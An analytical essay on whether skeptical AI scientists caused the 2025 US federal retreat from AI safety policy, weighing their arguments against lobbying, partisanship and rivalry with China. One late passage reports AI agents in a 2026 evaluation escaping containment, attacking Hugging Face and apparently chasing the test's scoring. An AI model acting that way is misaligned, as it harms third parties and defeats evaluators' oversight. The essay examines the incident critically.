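# Did Skeptical AI Scientists Drive the 2025 US Federal Turn Away from AI Safety?

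## What changed in 2025, and how influence can be tested

In 2025 the United States federal government changed the stated goals of its AI policy. Preventing serious harm from advanced AI had been one of the main goals under President Joe Biden. Under President Donald Trump, the stated goals became innovation, national security and American dominance in AI, and senior officials began to treat talk of safety as an obstacle.

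For about two years before this turn, several eminent AI researchers had publicly disputed catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, loss of human control or extinction. The best known of these skeptical scientists are Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's highest honor) and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, and Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team and runs a fund that builds AI start-ups. The policy came to resemble their views, but that by itself is weak evidence that they caused the change, because the officials who made it were also hearing from technology investors, people worried about China and their own party.

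### The turn in outline

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, through the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled 78 Biden-era actions. Three days later, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made "global AI dominance" federal policy and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. On February 11, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a testing body inside his department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The White House released its AI Action Plan on July 23, and Ford (2025),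 in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, described its focus as American supremacy in the race with China. On December 11, Trump signed an order setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Some federal safety work continued. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick's new center kept the job of testing AI systems for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The outline of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* includes investment in interpretability (the study of how AI models work inside), evaluations and biosecurity. The Council on Foreign Relations judged in *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* that repealing Biden's order had little substantive impact, because agencies had essentially finished the tasks in it. The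 government's language and stated purpose therefore changed more than its programs did. Any explanation has to account for both the change and the continuity, and an official who had come to believe that AI risks were imaginary would have had little reason to keep the bioweapons tests.

### Where the safety framing came from

The outlook that Trump's officials abandoned was quite new. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. That November the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park for governments, companies and researchers. There, 28 countries, including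 the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

Biden signed his AI order two days before the summit opened. Frazier (2025) wrote in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* that many of its core provisions aimed to mitigate risk. Large developers such as Google and OpenAI had to report to the government, and the administration set up AISI to check that leading models did not pose excessive risks to society. The Council on Foreign Relations described part of the institute's work as guarding against commercial releases that would make it easier for an adversary to design biological weapons.

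This safety framing, which treated serious harm from advanced AI as a main concern of government, owed much of its authority to scientists, so skeptical scientists are a plausible cause of its fall. If Hinton and Bengio could help put extinction on governments' agendas, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, could presumably help remove it.

But Biden's order also dealt with privacy, discrimination and the government's own use of AI, and in Washington "safety" came to cover these as well as catastrophic risk. A Republican official could detest the provisions on bias without having an opinion about extinction. An official who attacked "AI safety" in a speech was therefore not necessarily rejecting catastrophic risk, which is the only part of the subject that the scientists' dissent directly concerns.

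### Four explanations that could be false

According to the scientific-dissent explanation, officials dropped the safety framing because respected researchers persuaded them, directly or through others, that catastrophic risk was remote or imaginary. It fails if the officials had committed to the change before they heard the argument, or if they still believed in the danger when they changed the policy.

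A second possibility is that companies and investors lobbied successfully to remove rules that would have cost them money. The most important firm here is Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI and campaigns against regulating it. If lobbying explains the turn, the decisions should match what the firms asked for, even in small details that nobody else cared about. A decision that the firms opposed or never requested would count against this explanation.

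Another explanation is that officials sincerely believed safety rules would slow American developers and give China the lead. People who believed that should also have protected the lead in other ways, so Trump's promise in July 2025 to let Nvidia and AMD sell advanced chips to China counts against this explanation. It doesn't rule it out, because officials defended the sales as a way to keep Chinese firms dependent on American hardware.

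Partisan politics is the simplest explanation for the turn, but it is incomplete. On this account, Trump revoked Biden's AI order because it was Biden's, or because Republicans associated it with diversity programs and censorship. The January 20 revocation fits this well, since in its preamble Trump complained about diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism" and did not mention AI. But Frazier points out that Trump kept another Biden order, signed that same month, on energy for AI data centers. If party hostility were the only motive, Trump would have revoked that order too.

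These explanations need not exclude one another. In a 2019 addendum to *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), the political scientist David Collier endorsed work by Sherry Zaks, who argued that rival explanations of an event can also coincide, fit together or include one another. Such overlaps are common in the AI case. A lobbyist who wants fewer rules can quote a Turing Award winner who thinks the danger unreal, and the quotation may persuade a legislator more than the lobbyist's own arguments would. Lobbying and scientific dissent would then both have contributed, and it would make no sense to ask which was the real cause. The overlap can also occur in a single person, since LeCun worked for Meta, which releases open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) and had its own reasons to resist regulation.

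### What "drove" would mean

Saying that the skeptical scientists drove a decision means that without them it probably would not have happened, or would have come much later or in a clearly weaker form. This is the causing role, and the standard for it is demanding.

The scientists could also have supplied arguments to justify a decision that officials would have made anyway, for reasons of party politics, money or rivalry with China. Those arguments could still matter a good deal because they may shape the decision's scope, for instance by getting open-weight models a protection that nobody in the White House had thought about.

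The remaining role is lending authority to a policy after an official announces it. When critics object, the official or an ally points to an eminent researcher who agrees. That endorsement may help the policy survive, but it cannot have caused it, because it came afterward.

The scientists may also have had an indirect influence that is harder to classify. In 2023 and 2024 they may have made doubt about catastrophe respectable, so that a politician could later promise to scrap Biden's order without looking reckless. This could have happened without any meeting or citation. It would still be a causal contribution, but a diffuse one, and it would leave very little evidence to distinguish it from a general loss of interest in catastrophic risk.

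### Four tests

Four questions, put to each decision in turn, help to tell these roles apart.

| Test | Question | Counts for the scientists' influence | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Did the dissent come before the official took the position? | The official held another view, met the dissent, then changed | The official had already promised the decision |
| Text | Do the documents use the scientists' names or distinctive arguments? | A citation, or reasoning traceable to one of them | A full set of reasons with theirs missing |
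| Access | Did they or their allies reach the people deciding? | A documented meeting, or an adviser who passed their case on | No route, after a search that should have found one |
| Counterfactual | Would the decision probably have come anyway? | Officials wavered until the dissent settled the matter | Other pressures were already sufficient |

The date that matters is when Trump committed to a policy, which can be long before he signed it. Frazier notes that the January revocation kept a campaign promise. What scientists said after that promise cannot have prompted it, though it may have helped keep the promise alive. Later official accounts are also an unreliable guide to dates. In the December order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump linked the revocation of Biden's policy to the order of January 23,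 but he had revoked Biden's order on January 20.

The text test depends on how distinctive an argument is. In Paris, Vance warned that when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. This is the regulatory capture argument, the claim that leading AI companies promote fear of AI to win rules that shut out smaller rivals. Ng had made it, but so had venture investors, and suspicion of incumbents who ask for regulation is much older than the AI debate. The speech therefore shows that the argument had reached Vance's staff, but not who brought it to them. Even tracing a phrase to its source would not show how much it mattered. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, a study of AI executives' public writing, declined to make claims about how the texts affected their audiences, saying that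 such effects are notoriously difficult to establish.

Access alone doesn't establish influence. A meeting shows that someone had the opportunity to persuade a politician, but politicians often invite experts because the two already agree.

The counterfactual is the hardest of the four, because nobody can run 2025 again without LeCun and Ng. Comparison with other countries helps somewhat. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) records that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025, and that the international summits went from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. Britain had a Labour government at the time, so American party politics is not an obvious reason for the British change. That suggests a wider drift that might have reached Washington under any president.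 It is only a suggestion, because the paper holds that each of these shifts had an independent cause. The skeptical scientists were also heard as much in London as in Washington, so the comparison does not rule out their influence.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Political scientists use process tracing to explain single events, where there are too few cases for statistics and experiments are impossible. The researcher checks how well each piece of evidence fits every competing explanation. Collier classifies these tests by whether an explanation must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

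An explanation must pass some tests just to remain possible. Collier calls these hoop tests. For example, a murder suspect who was in another city that night is innocent, but being in the right city doesn't prove guilt, since thousands of other people were there too. Timing is a hoop test for influence. If an official was committed before any scientist's dissent could have reached him, the dissent did not cause the commitment. If the dissent came first, it is a possible cause, along with everything else that came first.

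A smoking-gun test is the reverse of a hoop test. An internal memo saying that a conversation with LeCun had changed the president's mind would strongly support the claim that the scientists had influence, while its absence would weaken the case only somewhat. Most of the available evidence is weaker than either kind. A shared argument or a friendly meeting is what Collier calls a straw in the wind, which fits an explanation without confirming it and whose absence would not eliminate it. He also describes doubly decisive evidence, which confirms one explanation and eliminates its rivals, but this is rare in the study of White House decisions. Collier warns that the categories are a rough guide. A straw in the wind can become a hoop test if the hypothesis is specific enough.

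More recent work on the method states the same idea in terms of probability. The odds on an explanation after seeing some evidence equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true and divided by its probability if the explanation is false.

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{false})}$$

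Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance that scientists drove a certain decision starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a memo crediting them would turn up 10% of the time if they had driven it and 0.5% of the time if they had not. The memo is then 20 times as likely to turn up if they drove the decision, so finding it raises the odds to 5 to 1, or about 83%.

Presidents seldom name private advisers in executive orders, so an order might omit the scientists 95% of the time if they had driven it and 99% of the time if they had not. The ratio of these likelihoods is about 0.96, so the omission lowers the probability that they drove the order from 20% to roughly 19%. The absence of LeCun's name from a public document is therefore weak evidence about what somebody told the president in private. The January 20 revocation is an extreme case because Trump gave no reason specific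 to AI, so the text doesn't mention a16z or China either.

In the December order, Trump gave reasons that included a race with adversaries, the cost to start-ups of complying with 50 different sets of state rules, and state laws that he accused of forcing ideological bias into AI models. He did not argue there that catastrophic risk is unreal. Because he was listing his reasons, the omission is somewhat stronger evidence against the scientists' dissent as a cause than the bare list of January 20 is. That evidence is limited, though, because a president picks public reasons partly for how they will sound to voters and stand up in court.

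Witnesses' accounts of influence also need to be treated with caution. Lobbyists have a motive to exaggerate their influence to clients, and officials would rather say a famous scientist persuaded them than a donor. Testimony is most credible when it goes against the witness's interest, for instance when an investor who paid for a campaign says the decision had been settled before the campaign began.

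## What the skeptical scientists argued and asked for

The scientists who disputed catastrophic risk made three claims that politicians and journalists often treat as one. They said that extinction is implausible, that regulating AI models themselves, rather than how people use them, would harm open research and small companies, and that the harm AI already does deserves more attention than harm it might do one day.

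A person can hold one of these three claims without holding the others. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, has pressed Congress to regulate AI. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejected predictions of extinction by 2030 and complained that the constant focus on them had made matters worse. A person can also take extinction seriously and still defend open-weight models, for fear that a handful of companies would otherwise control the technology. These differences matter for judging influence because each claim supports a different policy. An official persuaded by concerns about present harms would have wanted to keep the parts of Biden's AI order that dealt with discrimination, but Trump revoked the whole order.

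### Yann LeCun

LeCun was the bluntest of the skeptics. In 2023 he told the BBC that AI would not take over the world and that the idea was "a projection of human nature on machines", as Digital Trends reported. He made a fuller case in a January 2024 interview with TIME, where he argued that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, did not understand the physical world and could not really reason or plan. He thought no amount of extra text or computing power would bring them to human-level intelligence.

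He supported this by comparing the data used to train a language model with the data a young child takes in through sight. A language model learns from about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of about two bytes each, which a person would need 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second.

$$\text{model: } 10^{13} \times 2 = 2 \times 10^{13} \text{ bytes}$$

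$$\text{child: } 16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times (2 \times 10^{7}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

The child has taken in more than 50 times as much data, and LeCun concluded that most human knowledge is not learned through language. He thought a machine would first have to learn how the world behaves by watching it, and even then he expected it to reach a cat's intelligence well before a person's.

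The arithmetic is correct, but it compares raw bytes, and visual data is highly repetitive. The comparison also has little bearing on how dangerous AI could be. In LeCun (2023), *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, he pointed out to the Senate Intelligence Committee that a child can learn to fill a dishwasher and an AI system cannot. But an AI system wouldn't need that skill to help design a pathogen or break into a power grid.

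LeCun also argued that AI systems, even much smarter ones, would have no motive to dominate people. He told TIME that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy, while orangutans, which are solitary, have no such drive. Engineers will set the goals of AI systems, he said, and would be stupid to include domination. The usual reply is that a system needs no instinct for power to seek it, because power is useful for almost any goal.

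When the interviewer asked about people who might build a domineering AI on purpose, LeCun said that better AI would defeat it, as police and armies defeat criminals. The interviewer objected that police have a monopoly on force, but nobody would have one if anyone could download a powerful model. LeCun replied that Americans can already buy guns and that guns are the bigger danger, which doesn't address the objection. Citing a RAND Corporation study, he also said that current models did not make bioweapons easier to produce, but added that future systems were "a different story".

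LeCun's requests of government were moderate, although he was speaking for Meta. In Senate testimony in September 2023, he said that open models would keep the United States ahead of its adversaries, but that not every model should be open. He called the safety commitments that the Biden White House had obtained from AI companies "a critical step", and he welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements and standards for red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). Marco Rubio, whom Trump later made secretary of state, had a chance to hear LeCun's case as the committee's vice chairman, but that case was closer to Biden's policy than to Trump's.

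As he left Meta, LeCun began raising money for Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which builds the world-modeling systems he had been recommending (Smith, 2025). In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia and Samsung, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). LeCun didn't soften his doubts about catastrophe after leaving Meta, which suggests he hadn't held them only to please the company. He still has a commercial interest, since AMI's prospects depend partly on language models being a dead end, but he was calling them a dead end well before the company existed.

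### Andrew Ng

In November 2023, days after Biden signed his AI order, Ng said he wished he had pushed back harder against talk of existential risk. "I just have a hard time seeing how humanity could go extinct," he said in a report carried by the Press Herald. He also made the regulatory capture argument, that governments could use such fears as a pretext to pass rules that large companies could then shape. The same report quoted a partner at a16z, which had just written to Biden with similar complaints.

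He argued that people who worry about extinction should describe how it would happen, and he had not heard a description he believed. That is a fair demand to make of anyone proposing a law. But one person's failure to imagine how systems that don't exist yet could cause extinction is only weak evidence that they couldn't.

Ng's more distinctive idea is that governments should regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. He set it out in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (Ng, 2025), in February 2025, the week of Vance's Paris speech. He wrote that a laptop is neither safe nor unsafe, because that depends on how someone uses it, and he thought the same was true of AI. He wanted to stop harmful uses such as nonconsensual deepfake pornography, but he wanted people to say "responsible AI" instead of "AI safety" because "AI safety" implies that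 the technology itself can be dangerous.

In the same letter, Ng acknowledged that some products are different, such as an unsafe airplane, which is likely to crash even with a skilled and attentive pilot. The disagreement is largely about which comparison fits AI. A chatbot that answers questions is much like a laptop, but an AI agent that does things a careful user never asked for would be unsafe by Ng's airplane standard.

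Ng wrote that he was "thrilled" to see the US government focus on opportunity, and he blamed the Bletchley summit for slowing European AI by spending time on science-fiction fears. No other leading skeptic endorsed the turn as clearly. His endorsement came after Vance's speech and three weeks after Trump's orders, so at most it lent authority to the policy. Ng also had money at stake, since many of the start-ups his fund builds would benefit from cheap open models and light rules.

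### Fei-Fei Li

Li, a Stanford computer scientist, created ImageNet, the collection of labeled pictures that helped start the current era of AI. She had been chief scientist of AI at Google Cloud and served on a federal task force on a national AI research resource, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *AI is a tool, and its values are human values* (2024). She also founded World Labs, a start-up whose investors include a16z.

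Fei-Fei Li fits the label of skeptic less well than LeCun or Ng. Before the Paris summit she wrote in the *Financial Times* that AI policy should rest on "science, not science fiction", and that policymakers should look at AI as it is, not at futuristic scenarios of utopia or apocalypse. Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li says AI policy must be based on ‘science’*, a copy of a TechCrunch report, recounts her view that chatbots have no intentions, free will or consciousness, and that officials who understood this would avoid "the distraction of far-fetched scenarios". Her advice about what officials should focus on implies that catastrophe is unlikely, but she did not argue that it is impossible. A lack of consciousness would not rule out catastrophe either, because a system can do great damage without being aware of anything.

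Li gave the summit's opening address the day before Vance spoke. Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li warns policymakers not to let sci-fi sensationalism shape* reported that she asked for investment in an AI "ecosystem" in which universities, open-source communities and the public sector would work alongside large companies. Afterward she neither praised nor condemned the American change of course. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), an interview with participants from the institute she co-directs, she called technology a double-edged sword and recommended guardrails that would still protect innovation. She said ideologies had clashed at the summit but didn't take a side. She also mentioned a meeting with American officials and an event at the US embassy where Lynn Parker, the second-ranking official at the White House Office of Science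 and Technology Policy (OSTP), had spoken. Her access to officials was real, but it came after Trump had set the direction.

Her colleague Rob Reich was much harsher in the same interview, saying that neglecting safety for speed showed "a dangerous myopia". He also thought that DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had matched leading models at a fraction of the cost, had undermined the idea that safety advocates merely protect incumbents. He attributed the summit's move away from safety to French ambition, the open-source movement and DeepSeek. LeCun and Ng belonged to the open-source movement, so Reich's account implies that they had some indirect influence on the mood in Paris, though he did not mention their doubts about extinction.

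### Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed version of the skeptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They have the least obvious commercial interest of the group. Narayanan directs a university policy center. Kapoor once worked at Facebook, according to the biographies on their newsletter.

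By "normal" they meant that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its effects will arrive over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant. After a method is invented, companies must build products, customers must adopt them, and organizations must change how they work. Factory owners took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because they first had to redesign their factories around it. Adoption is even slower where mistakes have serious consequences. One widely used tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

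Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They didn't rule out catastrophe, but meant that research may yet show that the true risk is nil. They compared this risk to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. That number reflected imperfect measurement, and further observation settled the question. A 10% estimate for nuclear war is different, because no observation made today could reduce it to zero. The asteroid comparison is useful, but it doesn't support ignoring misalignment, since astronomers keep watching an asteroid that has a 2% chance of impact.

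Their main reason for expecting safety is that organizations don't hand important decisions to untested systems. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly, its owners would stop using it long before they considered putting it in charge of a factory. A system that behaves well during testing and badly afterward is harder to catch this way. They acknowledged that researchers had already seen some deception in leading models, but treated it as an engineering problem in which defenders have advantages, such as being able to examine a model's internals. The essay is much less reassuring for readers who doubt that inspection will keep up with deception, or who expect companies to deploy AI faster than they did electricity.

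The two wanted policy to favor "resilience", meaning preparing society to absorb shocks, over "nonproliferation", meaning limiting who can have powerful AI. They counted licenses, bans on open-weight models and export controls on chips as nonproliferation. They argued that a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so the best defenses against fraud are email filters and trained staff. They accepted that the risk of biological weapons is real but, by the same reasoning, wanted governments to control dangerous materials and equipment.

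The skeptical scientists were not against regulation. They asked for transparency from developers, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more public money for research on risks. They also thought, if AI turned out to be a normal technology, bias, mass surveillance, inequality and concentrated power would matter far more than AI escaping human control.

### Who held which claim

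| | Extinction is implausible | Rules on models harm open research | Present harms deserve more attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Yes; he called the idea "preposterous" | Yes | Not a main theme |
| Ng | Yes; he sees no path to it | Yes | Partly; he wants rules on harmful uses |
| Li | Implied, but not argued | Partly; she wants support for open-source work | Yes; policy should deal with AI as it is |
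| Narayanan and Kapoor | No; the risk is "speculative" and may be zero | Yes, for most limits on who may build or release models | Yes; their chief concern |

Support for openness united the group. On October 31, 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit opened, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which eventually drew 1,821 signatures. LeCun, Ng and Narayanan signed it. Other signers included Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, who are known for exposing racial bias in facial recognition; Alondra Nelson, who had led OSTP under Biden; and Anjney Midha of a16z.

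People with such different politics could sign because the text took no position on extinction. The signers acknowledged that open models carry risks, but thought public scrutiny made technology safer, and they wanted to help regulators monitor large AI systems. They described openness as the way to win "a race to AI safety". The statement is therefore not evidence that scientists had dismissed catastrophic risk or safety.

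### What they asked for and what they got

The administration gave them what they wanted on openness by encouraging open-weight models in its AI Action Plan. It also moved toward Ng's position on state laws. In *How the U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation*, published in July, Ng (2025) wrote that he was disappointed that Congress had dropped a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. He argued that states understood the technology poorly and that lobbyists for large companies do best when regulators are confused. He conceded that ten years might have been too long and suggested a two-year moratorium covering only the worst proposals. Trump renewed the effort to limit state regulation in his December order. But Ng was commenting on a measure that Republicans had already written and failed to pass, and AI companies wanted it at least as much as he did.

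Ng also claimed some success for the skeptics in Congress. He had taken part in the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of closed meetings with experts in 2023, and he wrote that the forum came to support innovation and dismiss fears of an "AI takeover". If he was right, the skeptics had changed minds in Washington before Trump returned to office. But Ng was a participant with a side in the argument, so his claim needs support from other sources.

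Although Trump's stated goal was AI dominance, his administration went directly against the skeptical scientists on research funding. In February 2025, amid layoffs and proposed cuts at the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, LeCun, the most famous of the skeptics, wrote that the United States "seems set on destroying its public research funding system" and that many scientists there were looking for a "Plan B". That system trains AI researchers. Goldman (2025), in *Trump's budget cuts threaten AI research, top scientists warn*, described how the administration had tried to cap what grants pay toward buildings, maintenance and staff. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told her that AI would not be exempt.

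Ng was "alarmed" too. In *Cut Research Funding, Weaken the Nation*, Ng (2025) recalled that lessons from his early, federally funded work led him to propose Google Brain. He warned that China was catching up partly because it funded open academic research generously. Lin and Hsiao reported in *Top AI experts warn Trump's budget cuts threaten US tech leadership* that Li shared Ng's concern about the proposed 2026 budget.

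The skeptics also got little of the oversight some of them had requested. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted more transparency from developers, but Trump had canceled the reporting requirements in Biden's order. The two had also criticized Trump's Department of Government Efficiency for "dubious" uses of AI. A week after the White House released the Action Plan, Stanford HAI announced in *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that Li and 19 other scholars had published a paper in *Science* on how evidence should guide governance of the most advanced AI.

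The administration agreed with the scientists mostly on points where technology investors also agreed with them, and it overrode them on science funding, the subject on which they had the best claim to be heard. This suggests that it picked the scientific opinions it found useful rather than taking scientists' advice. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the research cuts were part of a wider fight between Trump and the universities, and an adviser who had persuaded the White House about AI risk could still have failed to stop them.

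### Equally eminent opponents

Officials could easily find famous scientists who disagreed with the skeptics. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. When CBS asked him about the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he said it was "not inconceivable". In December 2023, Yoshua Bengio addressed the same Senate forum's session on "doomsday scenarios". Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, pointed out that GPT-2, the most advanced model of 2019, could not reliably count to ten, and that progress had been accelerating since then.

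Bengio and LeCun mostly agreed about the systems of 2023, which neither considered close to an existential threat. LeCun based his argument on what those systems could not do, while Bengio was concerned with how quickly they were improving. Events since then have favored Bengio on capabilities. AI systems now prove major open conjectures and carry out long software projects, which was hard to foresee for anyone who believed that language models could not reason or plan.

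The two camps had similar prizes and access to Congress. Biden and Trump could each have drawn on either camp, and their administrations drew on different ones. Scientific authority stayed roughly constant while policy changed, so it can't by itself explain the change. Something else must have made one camp more welcome in 2025, whether partisanship, money, fear of China or a feeling that the predicted dangers were not arriving.

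In a 2023 post, which a user copied into the online forum thread *Regulate Us!*, LeCun told an opponent that very few academics believed the doomsday scenarios and that Hinton, Bengio and a couple of others were vocal exceptions. Survey evidence doesn't support this. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, but that bias would have to be enormous to produce these results if very few researchers were worried.

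Later surveys are smaller. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence polled 475 people, mostly academics, for a 2025 report on the future of AI research, and 76% thought, like LeCun, that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level AI. Many researchers evidently shared his doubts about language models but not his confidence that nothing terrible could happen. All these answers predate the advances of 2026.

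### Where the skeptics stand in 2026

In September 2026, new warnings from inside the AI industry revived the argument about extinction, according to PBS News' *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026). The best-known skeptics did not change their views. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ng again dismissed the warnings as science fiction and as a wave of publicity meant to shape regulation. LeCun had said in May that talk of doom was "extremely destructive" and was making some high school students depressed, according to *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* (Angelo, 2026). By October he had "zero concerns" about extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

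By then LeCun had a new kind of evidence to explain. That July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that the agents' main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scored. LeCun blamed such incidents on leaks in sandboxes, the isolated environments where developers test software, according to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026). Better engineering may prevent a repeat, but poor containment explains only how the agents got out, not why they attacked another company's systems. In 2024 LeCun had treated a drive to dominate as something a machine would need to be dangerous, yet no engineer had given these agents one.

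LeCun has adjusted one part of his case. At an event in Seoul on October 12, he said that AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, but he made an exception for mathematics and software development, according to the South Korean reporter Park (2026) in *Yann LeCun: “AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction”*. He still opposed slowing development and said that, with proper safety standards, building AI would be safer than building jets. Aircraft makers need a government certificate before an airline can fly passengers in a new model.

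## The veto of California's SB 1047 in 2024

The clearest sign that skeptical scientists influenced American AI policy comes from California, a state that Democrats run. On September 29, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes. Li, Ng and LeCun had opposed it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had named Li in her statement against it. Although the veto came before Trump won the election and he had nothing to do with it, it gives a standard for judging the federal decisions, because people on both sides left a public record of whom they cited.

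### What the bill would have required

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, aimed the bill at the few companies that could afford to train the largest models. The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model whose training took more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered companies that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on extra data) if the fine-tuning took at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

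Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down, and publish a plan for managing its risks. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". That meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

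Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or about $10 million for a model just over the threshold.

The Center for AI Safety, which had organized the 2023 statement on extinction, co-sponsored the bill. Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk supported it, and Wiener worked on amendments with Anthropic. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Garrison Lovely, a journalist sympathetic to the bill, noted in The Guardian that it still passed with an average of two-thirds of each chamber in favor.

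### Li's article and the politicians who used it

Ng attacked the bill before Li did. In July he told Fortune (2024) that some proposals for regulating AI were sensible but SB 1047 was not. Writing in TIME in August, he compared AI to an electric motor, which can power a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. He repeated this argument for regulating applications after Vance's Paris speech. The comparison leaves out the worry of the bill's supporters that an AI model could teach someone to build a bomb, which a motor can't do.

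Politicians cited Li's criticism of the bill more visibly than any other scientist's. In an August 6 article for Fortune, Li (2024) argued that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee, hurt open-source software and cripple academic research. She also complained that it did nothing about bias or deepfakes. She did not discuss extinction or argue that catastrophe was unlikely.

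Li's most dramatic charge was that a mandatory "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community, because programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone might delete. When she wrote, the bill let the attorney general seek a court order to delete a model. The Legislature dropped that wording, and the final text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies of a model that they controlled. According to Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, Wiener maintained that the bill had never required them to shut down copies that others had downloaded. Li was right that SB 1047 did not deal with deepfakes. Gandhi agreed in *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from one of the bill's co-sponsors, but answered that other laws should deal with them.

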